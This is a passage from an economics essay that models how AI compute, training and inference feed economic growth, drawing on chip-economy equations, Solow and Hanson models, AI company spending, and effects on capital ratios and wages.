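Later tests suggest that the trade-off also fails when a developer tries to make up for weak training with a lot of inference. Every model in METR's tests eventually stopped gaining much from extra spending. GPT-5.2 also needed far fewer tokens than the older o4-mini to reach the same FrontierMath score. A constant c therefore probably understates the value of training for difficult work, because a weaker model may never succeed at it however long it runs.

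Erdil and Besiroglu set aside prices, which matter to anyone paying for the chips. Suppose a company doubles its compute and settles four times as many disputes. If the price per dispute falls by half, its revenue only doubles, so its revenue per chip doesn't change. If the price falls further, revenue per chip falls, even though each chip settles twice as many disputes.

### An economy that makes only chips

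Erdil and Besiroglu then imagine an economy in which AI systems make chips, and chips are the only capital. The economy reinvests all its output and no chip ever wears out. A fraction q of the chip stock K does training and the rest does inference:

dK/dt = (1 − q) × K × T^c
dT/dt = q × K.

The first equation gives the number of new chips per unit of time. The second adds to the model's total training. Take c = 1 and q = 1/2, and let K and T both start at 1. Then

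dK/dt = K × T/2 and dT/dt = K/2.

Dividing one by the other gives dK/dT = T, so K = T²/2 plus a constant. Since K = 1 when T = 1, the constant is 1/2:

K = (T² + 1)/2.

Putting this into the equation for training gives

dT/dt = (T² + 1)/4, or dT/(T² + 1) = dt/4.

The integral of the left-hand side is arctan T, which equals π/4 at the start. Therefore

arctan T = (π + t)/4, and T = tan((π + t)/4).

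The tangent grows without limit as its angle approaches π/2. The angle reaches π/2 at t = π, so both the model's training and the stock of chips become infinite at that time.

The table compares this with an economy that starts with the same chips and model but does no further training. One unit of time is how long a chip running the first model takes to make another chip.

| Time | Chips, if half do training | Chips, if none do training |
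|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 399 | 20 |
| 3.1 | 4,625 | 22 |
| 3.14 | 3.2 million | 23 |

Training slows the economy down at first, because half the chips are used for training instead of making more chips. The economy with training overtakes the one without it at about time 2.2. Without training, the stock of chips grows at a constant percentage rate, but with training that rate keeps rising, because each chip becomes more productive as the number of chips increases.

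A real stock of chips can't become infinite, so some of the assumptions must fail before time π. Assuming that chips don't wear out makes little difference. If they wore out at a rate of 10 per cent per unit of time, the stock would still become infinite, at about time 3.3 instead of 3.14.

The assumption that training always helps matters far more. If further training eventually stops making models better at chipmaking, output per chip stops rising and growth becomes exponential again. Delays matter too, because if a new chip takes a fixed time to build and install, output in the coming period depends only on chips that already exist. The stock of chips then stays finite at every date, though growth can still accelerate.

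The model also assumes that chip production rises in proportion to AI labour, which ignores possible shortages of factories, electricity and purified silicon. If production instead rises with AI labour to the power β, the stock becomes infinite in finite time only if β × (1 + c) is greater than 1. With c = 1, this means that quadrupling AI labour must more than double chip production. We can't tell whether it would from the argument about training and inference, because that depends on how chip factories work.

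### Better algorithms on the same chips

Developers can also improve a model without using more compute, by finding better ways to train it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and then separated the effect of compute from the effect of better methods:

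capability = k × ln(training compute) + b.

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA, because all the models in a generation used the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. To gain as much from compute alone, a developer would need

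e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

times as much of it. The training compute needed for a given capability therefore fell about sixfold a year.

This figure is very uncertain because it is based on only three families of fairly small models. Two of them give fourfold and fivefold improvements, the third gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. The estimate also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many help more in large training runs. In his invented example, one technique improves efficiency by 10 per cent in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times as large. A company with few chips would gain much less from such a discovery than a company with many.

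The central estimate fits other evidence. Leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, of which 0.3 came from better algorithms. According to Bengio and colleagues, the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, which at k = 0.168 would add another 0.27. The two contributions sum to 0.57, close to the observed gain, with slightly more than half coming from algorithms.

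In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, an improvement in training methods has the same effect as a larger T. If c = 1 and the developer used all of a sixfold gain to reduce the compute needed for existing abilities, a newly trained model could do six times as much work on the same chips. Developers usually use much of such a gain to train more capable models instead.

Better methods for running models also raise output. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate this gain at about threefold a year for open-weight models and compare it to owning more chips. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that gains from hardware and algorithms multiply. If the world's computing capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year and each operation does three times as much, the amount of work at a fixed level of ability grows almost eightfold.

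In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gives algorithms even more weight, attributing most of the growth in capability in recent years to them. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10^26 operations. In autumn 2025, OpenAI's inference chips could have performed 10^26 operations in about ten days. Bengio and colleagues similarly note that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but does better on a range of benchmarks.

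According to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the 10^26 figure includes later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov, a participant in the discussion, points out that "most" allows for the possibility that the largest models used more. The figure also covers only the run that produced each model. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need a lot of it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. A company with few chips would have found fewer of the algorithms that now let it train models with so little compute, so algorithms and compute are not fully separate causes.

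Reinforcement learning is the stage after pretraining, in which a model practises tasks and a program adjusts the model's weights to favour the attempts that score well. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports data on OpenAI's models that show the effect of this stage. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. AECI is Anthropic's internal index of overall capability.

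| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are almost equal at predicting text, but their capability scores span 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them but scores well below o3. Some of o1 and o3's advantage comes from writing out long reasoning before answering, which uses more inference compute. Reinforcement learning improved every copy of o1 and o3 but also made each copy slower to finish a job.

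The relation between pretraining and capability isn't stable either. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports an estimate by METR that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did between 2022 and 2025. Measured capability hasn't sped up nearly as much. A formula with a single T and a fixed c can't describe this, since it treats all training compute as equally useful.

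### How companies divide their chips

If a company has a fixed amount of compute and output is proportional to I × T^c, it produces the most when it spends c/(1 + c) of its compute on training. That is half if c = 1 and two thirds if c = 2.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of this went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). OpenAI may have devoted a larger share to customers. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's AI workforce in 2025, it assumed that about 44 per cent of OpenAI's compute was available for inference.

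Anthropic's split doesn't show that c is 2. A growing company trains models for the customers it expects to have later, and Anthropic is growing fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year. A model trained in spring could therefore run on a much larger fleet by autumn, which makes it worthwhile to spend more on training than the current number of customers would justify.

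Research and development also includes much more than training the models that customers use. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, as Tadepalli (2026) explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, and most ideas never reach a product. Some research compute is inference, because reinforcement learning and producing training data both involve running models on a large scale.

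Companies rarely publish a finer breakdown. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that developers report regularly on how they allocate compute, and gives some of its own figures. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), research led by AI systems took about 12 per cent of the company's research compute in one week of July 2026, and safety work took about 6 per cent. Neither figure separates final training runs from experiments, a split needed to measure T.

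How developers divide their chips between research and serving customers limits how much AI labour the rest of the economy gets from new chips. If a developer doubles its chips and uses all the new ones for research, its customers get no more work done until a better model arrives. Genewein and colleagues warn that much of the coming decade's extra compute may go to research or large simulations, in which case the cost of ordinary AI work would fall more slowly than they estimated.

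### A better model and a better machine

When a toolmaker designs a better lathe, the lathes already in workshops don't improve. The furniture workshop has ten machines, one of which wears out each year. If the new design is 20 per cent more productive and the owner replaces only worn-out machines, her capacity rises by 2 per cent in the first year and takes ten years to rise by 20 per cent. By contrast, an AI company can improve all its copies as soon as it loads a better model onto the chips it already owns.

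The contrast has exceptions. A workshop can get more from its old lathes by arranging the work better, and many modern machines receive software updates. AI companies have to buy new hardware for some improvements, such as the GB300's faster memory.

A better model may also be larger. If each copy does 20 per cent more work but needs 50 per cent more chips, the company can run only two thirds as many copies on its existing chips, and its total output falls by 20 per cent. Older chips may also lack the memory to run the new model efficiently. In these cases the company has to buy chips to get the full benefit of the upgrade, just as a factory has to buy new lathes to benefit from a better lathe design.

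Models also become obsolete much faster than lathes. Anthropic released Fable 5 (AECI score 169.9) in June 2026, then Fable 5.1 (174.6) and Fable 5.2 (179.4) within the next six months. A model's weights don't wear out, but few customers want an older model at the same price. In Erdil and Besiroglu's chip economy, by contrast, T never shrinks, so all past training compute still counts towards the latest model. A developer that trains each new model from scratch has to spend most of T again, although it keeps what it learned about how to train.

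## What happens when output is reinvested in machines or in AI workers

An insurer can spend its profits on more office equipment, but its claims handlers can only use so much of it. If it instead buys chips to run AI that settles claims, it adds workers as well as equipment. In standard models of economic growth, reinvesting in machines alone eventually stops raising output. Reinvesting in both machines and AI workers may keep raising output indefinitely, depending on how much the chips cost, how fast they depreciate and whether some other input runs short.

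### Machines with a fixed workforce

Suppose a country saves a fraction s of its output Y each year and spends it on machines, while a fraction δ of its capital K wears out. Its capital then changes each year by

change in K = sY − δK.

This equation is the core of the growth model that the economist Robert Solow published in 1956. In an example country with a fixed workforce, constant technology and a capital share of one third, output per worker is the cube root of capital per worker. The country saves 25 per cent of its output, and 5 per cent of its capital wears out each year.

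| Capital per worker | Output per worker | Investment | Wear | Growth of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.59 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 4.9% |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.3% |
| 11.2 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0% |

Wear rises in proportion to capital, but output and investment rise much more slowly, because each extra machine adds less than the one before. Growth stops when the two are equal. With k for capital per worker,

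0.25 × k^(1/3) = 0.05 × k, so k^(2/3) = 5 and k = 11.2.

Output per worker settles at the square root of 5, or 2.24. If the country doubles its saving rate to 50 per cent, capital per worker nearly triples to 31.6, but output per worker rises by only 41 per cent, to 3.16, and then stops growing again. Consumption per worker falls slightly, from 1.68 to 1.58, because maintaining the machines now takes half of output.

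Experience broadly fits this pattern. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, an essay on the economist Thomas Piketty's theory of inequality, notes that returns fell as societies accumulated capital, fast enough to keep capital's share of income from exploding. It puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour well below 1. Solow's example uses a value of 1, so returns in a real economy with a fixed workforce may fall faster than in the table.

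### When owners can buy labour too

Now suppose that chips can do all the work of the human workforce, and that one unit of spending on chips buys one unit of labour. With C for the value of the chips,

Y = K^(1/3) × C^(2/3).

An owner will divide spending so that the last unit earns the same either way. A unit of machines earns Y/(3K) and a unit of chips earns 2Y/(3C), which are equal when C is twice K. One third of total wealth W therefore goes into machines and two thirds into chips:

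Y = (W/3)^(1/3) × (2W/3)^(2/3) = 0.53 × W.

Output is now proportional to wealth, so the millionth unit of wealth adds as much as the first. If the country again saves a quarter of its output,

growth = 0.25 × 0.53 − δ = 13.2% − δ.

At 5 per cent depreciation, wealth grows by 8.2 per cent a year indefinitely, doubling in just under nine years. In this case, a higher saving rate has a lasting effect on growth. Doubling the saving rate would raise growth from 8.2 to 21.5 per cent a year.

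The 0.53 follows from an assumption about prices rather than from a measurement. Trammell and Korinek allow for any price through θ, the amount of labour that one unit of chips replaces, and their model also shows when owners would start to buy chips. In the steady state of Solow's country, a worker earns 1.49 a year and a machine earns 6.7 per cent of its price. Chips that replace one worker would also earn 6.7 per cent if they cost 22.4, or 15 years' wages. If chips and machines depreciated at the same rate, owners would buy chips at any lower price. If chips lost 20 per cent of their value a year while machines lost 5, chips would have to earn 15 percentage points more, and the highest acceptable price would fall to 4.6 years' wages.

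This can happen even if chip prices do not fall. If general technology keeps improving, wages rise until an artificial worker is cheaper than a human one. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect accumulation to drive growth eventually, as long as machines that can do all work are possible at some price. After that point, adding capital no longer raises wages, because employers can buy artificial workers instead of bidding for human ones. Better general technology still raises wages, but with a capital share of one third, wages fall if θ improves more than three times as fast as general technology.

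### Chips that lose their value quickly

Chips probably lose value much faster than lathes or buildings. If they lose 20 per cent a year while other capital still loses 5, and two thirds of wealth is in chips, average depreciation is 15 per cent and growth is about −1.8 per cent. Reinvestment in chips could no longer keep the country growing, though it would not shrink to nothing, because people could still do the work. This result is close to the line between growth and decline, since a saving rate of 28.4 per cent instead of 25 would hold wealth steady.

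Cheaper or better chips change the result more. Output is proportional to θ^(2/3), where θ is the labour each unit of spending buys, so doubling θ raises output by 59 per cent.

| Labour per unit of spending on chips | Growth if chips lose 5% a year | Growth if chips lose 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3% | −6.7% |
| 1 | 8.2% | −1.8% |
| 2 | 16.0% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 28.3% | 18.3% |

A better model has the same effect as a cheaper chip. If the output of larger fleets also pays for more training, θ rises with the number of chips, and the growth rate keeps increasing.

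How fast real chips lose value is disputed. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) gives three figures for a chip's life: seven to nine years physically, six years in company accounts, and three years according to sceptical investors. If a chip's life is treated as a constant yearly loss, growth in the example would be 3.2 per cent with a life of eight years, 0.5 per cent with six, and −10.7 per cent with three.

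Much of the argument about how long AI chips last concerns reported profit. Rajgopal (2026) explains in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that a company records a $40,000 chip with a four-year life as a depreciation expense of $10,000 a year. If the company assumes eight years instead, the yearly expense halves and reported profit rises, although the chip works no better. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's head, replies that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer.

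The reason chips lose value matters more for growth. They lose it mostly through obsolescence, because they seldom break. Zeoli finds that operators of Delta, an American academic computing cluster, replaced 0.36 per cent of one type of Nvidia chip a year and 0.82 per cent of a newer type. Google's cloud business kept its P100 chips in service until September 2026, nine years after their launch, and retired them while they still worked.

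Obsolescence harms growth much less than wear does. Suppose chips lose 20 per cent of their price in a year only because new chips supply 25 per cent more labour for the same money. In the example, the market value of the country's wealth still falls by 1.8 per cent in the first year. But its old chips work as well as before and its new ones are cheaper, so output rises by 14 per cent. From the second year, wealth grows too. Wealth would keep falling by 1.8 per cent a year only if chips wore out or owners had to scrap them early.

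Owners sometimes have to scrap working chips because an old chip takes up electricity and space that a new one could use better. Rajgopal adds that an investment in chips hasn't necessarily paid off just because the chips still work. A chip that runs for eight years can lose money if competition drives down the price of its work after two years.

### What a fixed input does

Reinvesting output can't create more land, and energy supplies may be slow to expand. Suppose an input that can't expand earns 5 per cent of income, and machines and chips earn the rest. Each doubling of wealth then lowers output per unit of wealth by about 3.4 per cent. In the example with 5 per cent depreciation, growth starts at 8.2 per cent and falls to 6.8 per cent once wealth has grown tenfold and to 4.4 per cent once it has grown a thousandfold. Growth stops once wealth has grown 280-million-fold. If the fixed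 input earns 20 per cent of income, growth stops once wealth has grown 130-fold.

So diminishing returns come back, but if fixed inputs earn only a small share of income, they take a very long time to stop growth. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5 per cent, and note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface. The resource share stays small only if other inputs can replace the scarce one fairly well. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the owners of land or energy would take a growing part of income, and output would approach a ceiling.

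With a fixed input, growth in the long run has to come from better technology. Reinvestment still multiplies the effect of technology, because higher output pays for more capital, which raises output again. Let a be the share of income that goes to inputs people can buy with output, and g the yearly rate of technological progress. If wealth and output grow at the same rate,

growth = g + a × growth, so growth = g ÷ (1 − a).

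The table applies this to technological progress of 1 per cent a year.

| Inputs that reinvestment can expand | Share of income, a | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Machines only | 0.33 | 1.5% |
| Capital, computers and AI workers, with Hanson's shares | 0.77 | 4.3% |
| Everything except land, with land at 5% | 0.95 | 20% |
| Everything | 1 | Keeps accelerating |

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, use this multiplier to examine automation. In the simplest version of their argument, taken from the economist Joseph Zeira, a is the share of tasks that machines can do. This implies that two centuries of automation should have raised both the growth rate and capital's share of income, but both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Aghion, Jones and Jones explain the mismatch by arguing that tasks still done by people can hold back the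 whole economy, even when few such tasks remain.

If machines do every task, that obstacle disappears. Output is then A × K, where A is the output of one unit of capital, and

growth = g + s × A − δ.

The example with purchased labour follows this formula with A = 0.53 and g = 0. If A also rises by 2 per cent a year, growth starts at 10.2 per cent and reaches about 23.5 per cent after 35 years, when A has doubled. In this kind of explosion, growth keeps rising but output is finite on every date. Aghion and colleagues distinguish it from one in which output becomes infinite by a particular date, which can occur in their models when machines also do research.

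The best-known figure for growth with artificial workers comes from Hanson's 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. He calculated that the world economy would grow by 45 per cent a year once computers could replace human labour, compared with 4.3 per cent without them. He gave labour 25 per cent of income, ordinary capital 50 per cent and computers 2 per cent. The remaining 23 per cent went to inputs that people could not expand, so reinvestment alone could not keep the economy in his model growing.

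Most of the 45 per cent comes from another assumption, that the price of computers halves every two years. If the price stayed constant, growth with AI workers would be only 4.3 per cent, by coincidence the same as in his economy without them. If the price halved every four years, growth would be about 25 per cent. Falling prices have such a large effect because computers and their labour account for 27 per cent of income in his AI economy, instead of 2 per cent.

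Hanson called his assumptions conservative. That is true of the large fixed share, but he also makes the generous assumptions that machines never wear out and can start work as soon as they are ordered. His model does account for obsolescence through falling computer prices. A computer that will cost half as much in two years has to earn about 35 per cent a year on top of normal interest, or investors will wait to buy. Human wages then fall as fast as computer prices, unless owners of capital particularly want services from people. If such jobs keep 5 per cent of income, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

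He also cited a projection from historical trends, with large uncertainty, that the world economy would start to double every year or two around 2025, but growth has not come close to that rate.

### How quickly an economy could copy itself

Models with two or three inputs leave out the supply chain behind a chip or a machine. *The AI industrial explosion*, a series that appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2026, includes it by using US government data on what 398 industries buy from one another. For example, steel requires ore, coal and electricity, machinery requires steel, and a factory requires machinery and concrete. The series adds figures for how much equipment each industry uses and how fast that equipment wears out. It then calculates the Von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest rate at which the industries could grow together if all output were reinvested in production.

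The calculation then replaces every worker with a robot, a share of a computer, or both. A robot costs $30,000, and a server with eight chips costs $425,000, including its building and cooling. The series assumes that matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations per second, so one server replaces more than 100 people. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI of about 117 workers for every eight chips, though the match may be a coincidence, and Epoch AI's estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do.

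On these assumptions, the economy could double in about a year. If robots and compute cost ten times as much, doubling would take just over two years with factories running their present hours. If people consumed part of the output and saved the rest at moderate rates, doubling would take about two years. These figures do not depend on better technology, but they require an economy that makes far more machinery and metal than today's, and the author expects that shift to take several years.

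The series also tests some obstacles to growth. Poorer ores would require two to three times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper or nickel, but this would lower the 79 per cent growth rate by only about 2 percentage points. Oil is a more serious problem, because building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. An economy running on solar power and batteries or on nuclear power would grow more slowly. Construction delays matter more the faster the economy grows, because a factory that takes two years to finish ties up capital that could have more than doubled in that time.

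In the comments below the series, one reader argues that chip factories could be the bottleneck because they are complex and take years to build. The author replies that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could make up for long delays by building more factories at once. That may be true of an economy designed for growth, but the reader has a point in the short run, since AI chips are already scarce in 2026.

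The largest assumption is that robots and AI can do everything, including mining, construction and repairs. The author accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right, but argues that they are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, similarly found explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but saw too little evidence for high confidence, partly because of possible regulation and physical bottlenecks.

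### A loop with partial automation

Epoch AI's *GATE* describes the period before everything is automated. Society invests in chips and in research on hardware and software. More computation lets AI do more kinds of task and supplies more AI workers for each task it can already do. Output rises, which leaves more to invest, and the cycle repeats. Unlike Hanson's machines, those in GATE are not available immediately, because expanding chips or other capital quickly costs extra. Users of the model can also add a fixed input such as land.

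GATE is more a tool for comparing scenarios than a forecast. Its central result is that the loop can speed up growth, but how much depends heavily on the user's assumptions about the computation needed for full automation, the cost of rapid investment and the difficulty of doing without human tasks. With full automation, the effects are very large. *The AI industrial explosion* lists 2025 work by Epoch AI, presumably GATE, among several estimates that a fully automated economy could double in about a year.

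Epoch AI acknowledges many of the model's weaknesses. The model doesn't account for shortages of training data, treats algorithmic progress as a single quantity, and has a fixed list of tasks, so people never find new kinds of work. It also leaves out all technological progress unrelated to AI, an omission that would tend to make its growth rates too low.

Another weakness of the model probably makes its estimates too high. It assumes that one planner chooses all investment for the benefit of society as a whole and, in the basic version, knows in advance what AI will be able to do. Real investors don't know this, and they care about the revenue they can collect, not the total benefit. Epoch AI offers optional extensions for both problems and expects uncertainty to reduce investment.

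### Who pays for the chips

AI companies put a great deal of money back into compute. According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic just under $10 billion between July and September 2026. That was almost 60 per cent of its revenue, which rose to $17.0 billion from $11.6 billion in the second quarter. This share is not comparable with the 25 per cent saving rate in the examples, because much of the money pays to rent chips that other companies own, and some of it only maintains existing capacity.

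Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It mainly blamed compute bought on short contracts, which costs significantly more than compute under its long-term deals. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts the amount of short-term compute at $5 billion. A company that needs chips at once pays a premium, so each unit of spending buys less labour than in the growth model, where an owner can always buy more at the same price.

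Price cuts and discounts also reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Such cuts pass part of the gain from cheaper AI work to customers and leave the company less to reinvest.

Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 to $175 billion in expected compute payments. The commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly or investors supply the difference.

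So far, investors have supplied much of the money. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit, which excludes the cost of staff shares and charitable donations, was 15 per cent of revenue, or about $2.5 billion in the quarter. At that rate, the company would need more than 14 years to accumulate the $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit that it held at the end of September. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) cites reports that the company hoped to raise about $100 billion more in a public share sale, which equals roughly ten years of adjusted profit.

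Even Google, which makes large profits, has looked for outside money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions its plan to raise $80 billion for AI. Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 reconstructed from the record* describes a proposed deal in which a separate company would borrow about $36 billion, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. As of June 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that the deal had closed.

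These cases don't give a figure for the whole industry, but they affect how to interpret the growth of compute. For a country, outside finance makes little difference to Solow's equation, because one firm's borrowing is another person's saving. A single industry, however, can grow much faster than its own output would allow by attracting savings that would otherwise have paid for houses or factories. Rapid growth in the world's computing capacity therefore doesn't show that chips earn enough to pay for their own expansion. This growth can continue while investors expect future profits, but AI's share of total investment can't rise forever.

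### Measuring whether capital reproduces itself

Money can buy more chips even if people still do the work of making them. For output to grow without human workers, machines have to do that work throughout the supply chain. The economist Phil Trammell, Korinek's co-author, has proposed a way to measure how close they are to this, which he discusses in a Forethought podcast. His measure tracks how much of each dollar spent on a product ultimately goes to owners of capital and how much goes to workers, including those at suppliers and at the suppliers' suppliers.

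Suppose a chip sells for $100. The factory's owners receive $50, its workers $20 and its suppliers $30. Of the suppliers' $30, traced back through every earlier stage, $20 goes to owners and $10 to workers. Owners receive $70 in total, so the chip's network-adjusted capital share is 70 per cent. A share of 100 per cent would mean that nobody in the supply chain earned wages, and that capital could reproduce itself without human labour.

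Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which Trammell works on, tracks this share for electronics and for whichever industry has the highest. As of July 2026, the electronics share was flat or falling slightly, and the highest share was flat and below its peak from earlier in the century. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a discussion with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, one of the speakers draws the same conclusion from these shares, that in a sense nothing has yet been completely automated.

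The tracker follows 12 indicators and finds no decisive evidence of an economic transformation. It rates six as neutral, including growth in output and productivity. Four, such as interest rates and electricity generation, give mild evidence. The two that give strong evidence are capital's share of all income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both were already rising before the recent advances in AI, and the tracker's method counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence, so they are a poor measure of what AI has added.

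The self-reproduction share also has limits as a measure of automation. National accounts treat profit as income from capital, so a chip maker that raises its prices can push the share up without automating anything. The share can also stay flat while machines take over more tasks if the remaining human work becomes more expensive, as one would expect from Aghion and colleagues' argument. A share well below 100 per cent shows that people are still part of the chain, but not how many of their tasks are left to automate.

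## What happens to the ratio of capital to labour when AI workers multiply

An insurer that buys chips to run AI claims handlers adds to both its capital and its labour, so whether its capital-to-labour ratio rises or falls depends on what it counts as capital and as labour. Capital per person is all its capital, including chips, divided by the number of people it employs. Equipment per worker is its non-compute capital divided by all its workers, human and AI. Chips per AI worker is its chips divided by the number of AI workers they support. These three ratios can move in different directions, and they affect wages differently.

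### What an AI worker costs in capital

The following arithmetic is only illustrative. Denain and colleagues estimated that OpenAI could match 7 million workers with 480,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.07 chips per AI worker. Epoch AI puts the cost of a data centre with the computing power of about 700,000 H100s at $35 billion, which is $50,000 per chip including the building and power supply. One AI worker therefore takes about $3,400 of capital, but the workforce estimate is so uncertain that the figure could be anywhere from $80 to $60,000.

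Renting is similarly cheap. At the market rate of about $2 per H100-hour that Epoch AI uses, running 0.07 chips around the clock costs $3.30 a day.

A human worker uses far more capital than that. In the Solow example, each person works with capital worth 7.5 years' wages, which comes to $450,000 at 2,000 hours a year and the $30 hourly wage in *The AI industrial explosion*. But the $3,400 replaces only the person, not the capital the person works with. An AI claims handler may need little besides chips, but an AI system that runs a furniture factory still needs the factory.

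Suppose a company has 100 employees and $45 million of buildings and equipment. It buys chips for 900 AI workers, and later switches to a model that does the same work with half the compute.

| | Before | With 900 AI workers | With the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital per person | $450,000 | $481,000 | $481,000 |
| Equipment per worker | $450,000 | $45,000 | $24,000 |
| Chips per AI worker | – | $3,400 | $1,700 |

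Capital per person rises slightly, which would normally suggest higher wages. But equipment per worker, counting AI workers, falls by 90 per cent and then by nearly half of what remains, even though the company has not sold any equipment.

In practice, the value in the third row has probably been falling fast. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) cites an estimate by Korinek and McKelvey that US spending on AI compute grew by more than 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000 per cent a year. If those rates are right, the compute cost of a unit of AI output fell by almost 90 per cent each year. This result depends heavily on the quality adjustment, which counts a better answer as more output.

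The gap between the cost of an AI worker and the cost of equipping one matters most when there are many AI workers. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Spending all of that on inference chips at $50,000 each would add 290 million AI workers at the 2025 exchange rate. Giving each of them as much capital as a human worker has in the Solow example would cost about $130 trillion.

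### Ten times the labour, the same machines

Suppose that AI increases a country's total labour tenfold, that AI workers can do everything people do, and that non-compute capital stays the same. With a Cobb-Douglas function and a capital share of one third, output rises to

10^(2/3) = 4.6 times its old level.

Ten times as many workers share the same machines, so output per worker falls to 46 per cent. With σ = 0.5 and the same starting share, output is

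1 ÷ (1/3 + (2/3)/10) = 2.5 times its old level,

and however many workers the country adds, it can never exceed 3. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its starting level.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2.5 | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| Output per worker | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Wage | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Return on capital | 6.3 | 4.6 | 2.4 |

When AI workers multiply, a low σ is bad for human workers, although it usually helps them because machines are of little use without them. Labour is now the abundant input, so each additional worker adds very little, and the wage falls by 94 per cent when σ is 0.5. Even in the Cobb-Douglas case, where labour still earns two thirds of income, nine tenths of that goes to the owners of chips, so human workers' share of total income falls from 67 per cent to under 7.

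In the Solow example, the return on capital jumps from 6.7 to 31 per cent, which gives investors a reason to build more machines. If the country keeps saving a quarter of its output and invests all of those savings in non-compute capital, while total labour stays at ten times its old level, wages recover as follows.

| Years after the increase | Wage, σ = 0.5 | Wage, σ = 1 | Wage, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
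| 0 | 6% | 46% | 77% |
| 10 | 18% | 66% | 86% |
| 20 | 34% | 77% | 90% |
| 50 | 75% | 92% | 97% |

Recovery is slowest with σ = 0.5, because the country has less output to save from. Recovery would be faster if people saved more in response to the high return. In the Cobb-Douglas case, saving half of output would bring wages back to their old level in about 17 years.

Wages would then be no higher than before, although the country would produce ten times as much. All the extra income would go to owners of machines and chips. If AI labour kept growing, wages would not recover even to their old level. If it doubled every year, for example, the wage in the Cobb-Douglas model would settle at about a quarter of its old level for as long as the doubling continued. Owners would probably slow this growth themselves, since an AI worker earns no more than the human wage and machines would by then be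 the better investment.

### The race between automation and capital accumulation

The tenfold example leaves people no work of their own. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask what happens while some tasks still require a person. In their model, output requires many tasks that replace one another poorly. Machines can do a share Φ of the tasks, people can do all of them, and one unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one person. With σ = 0.5, which they describe as a standard value, output is

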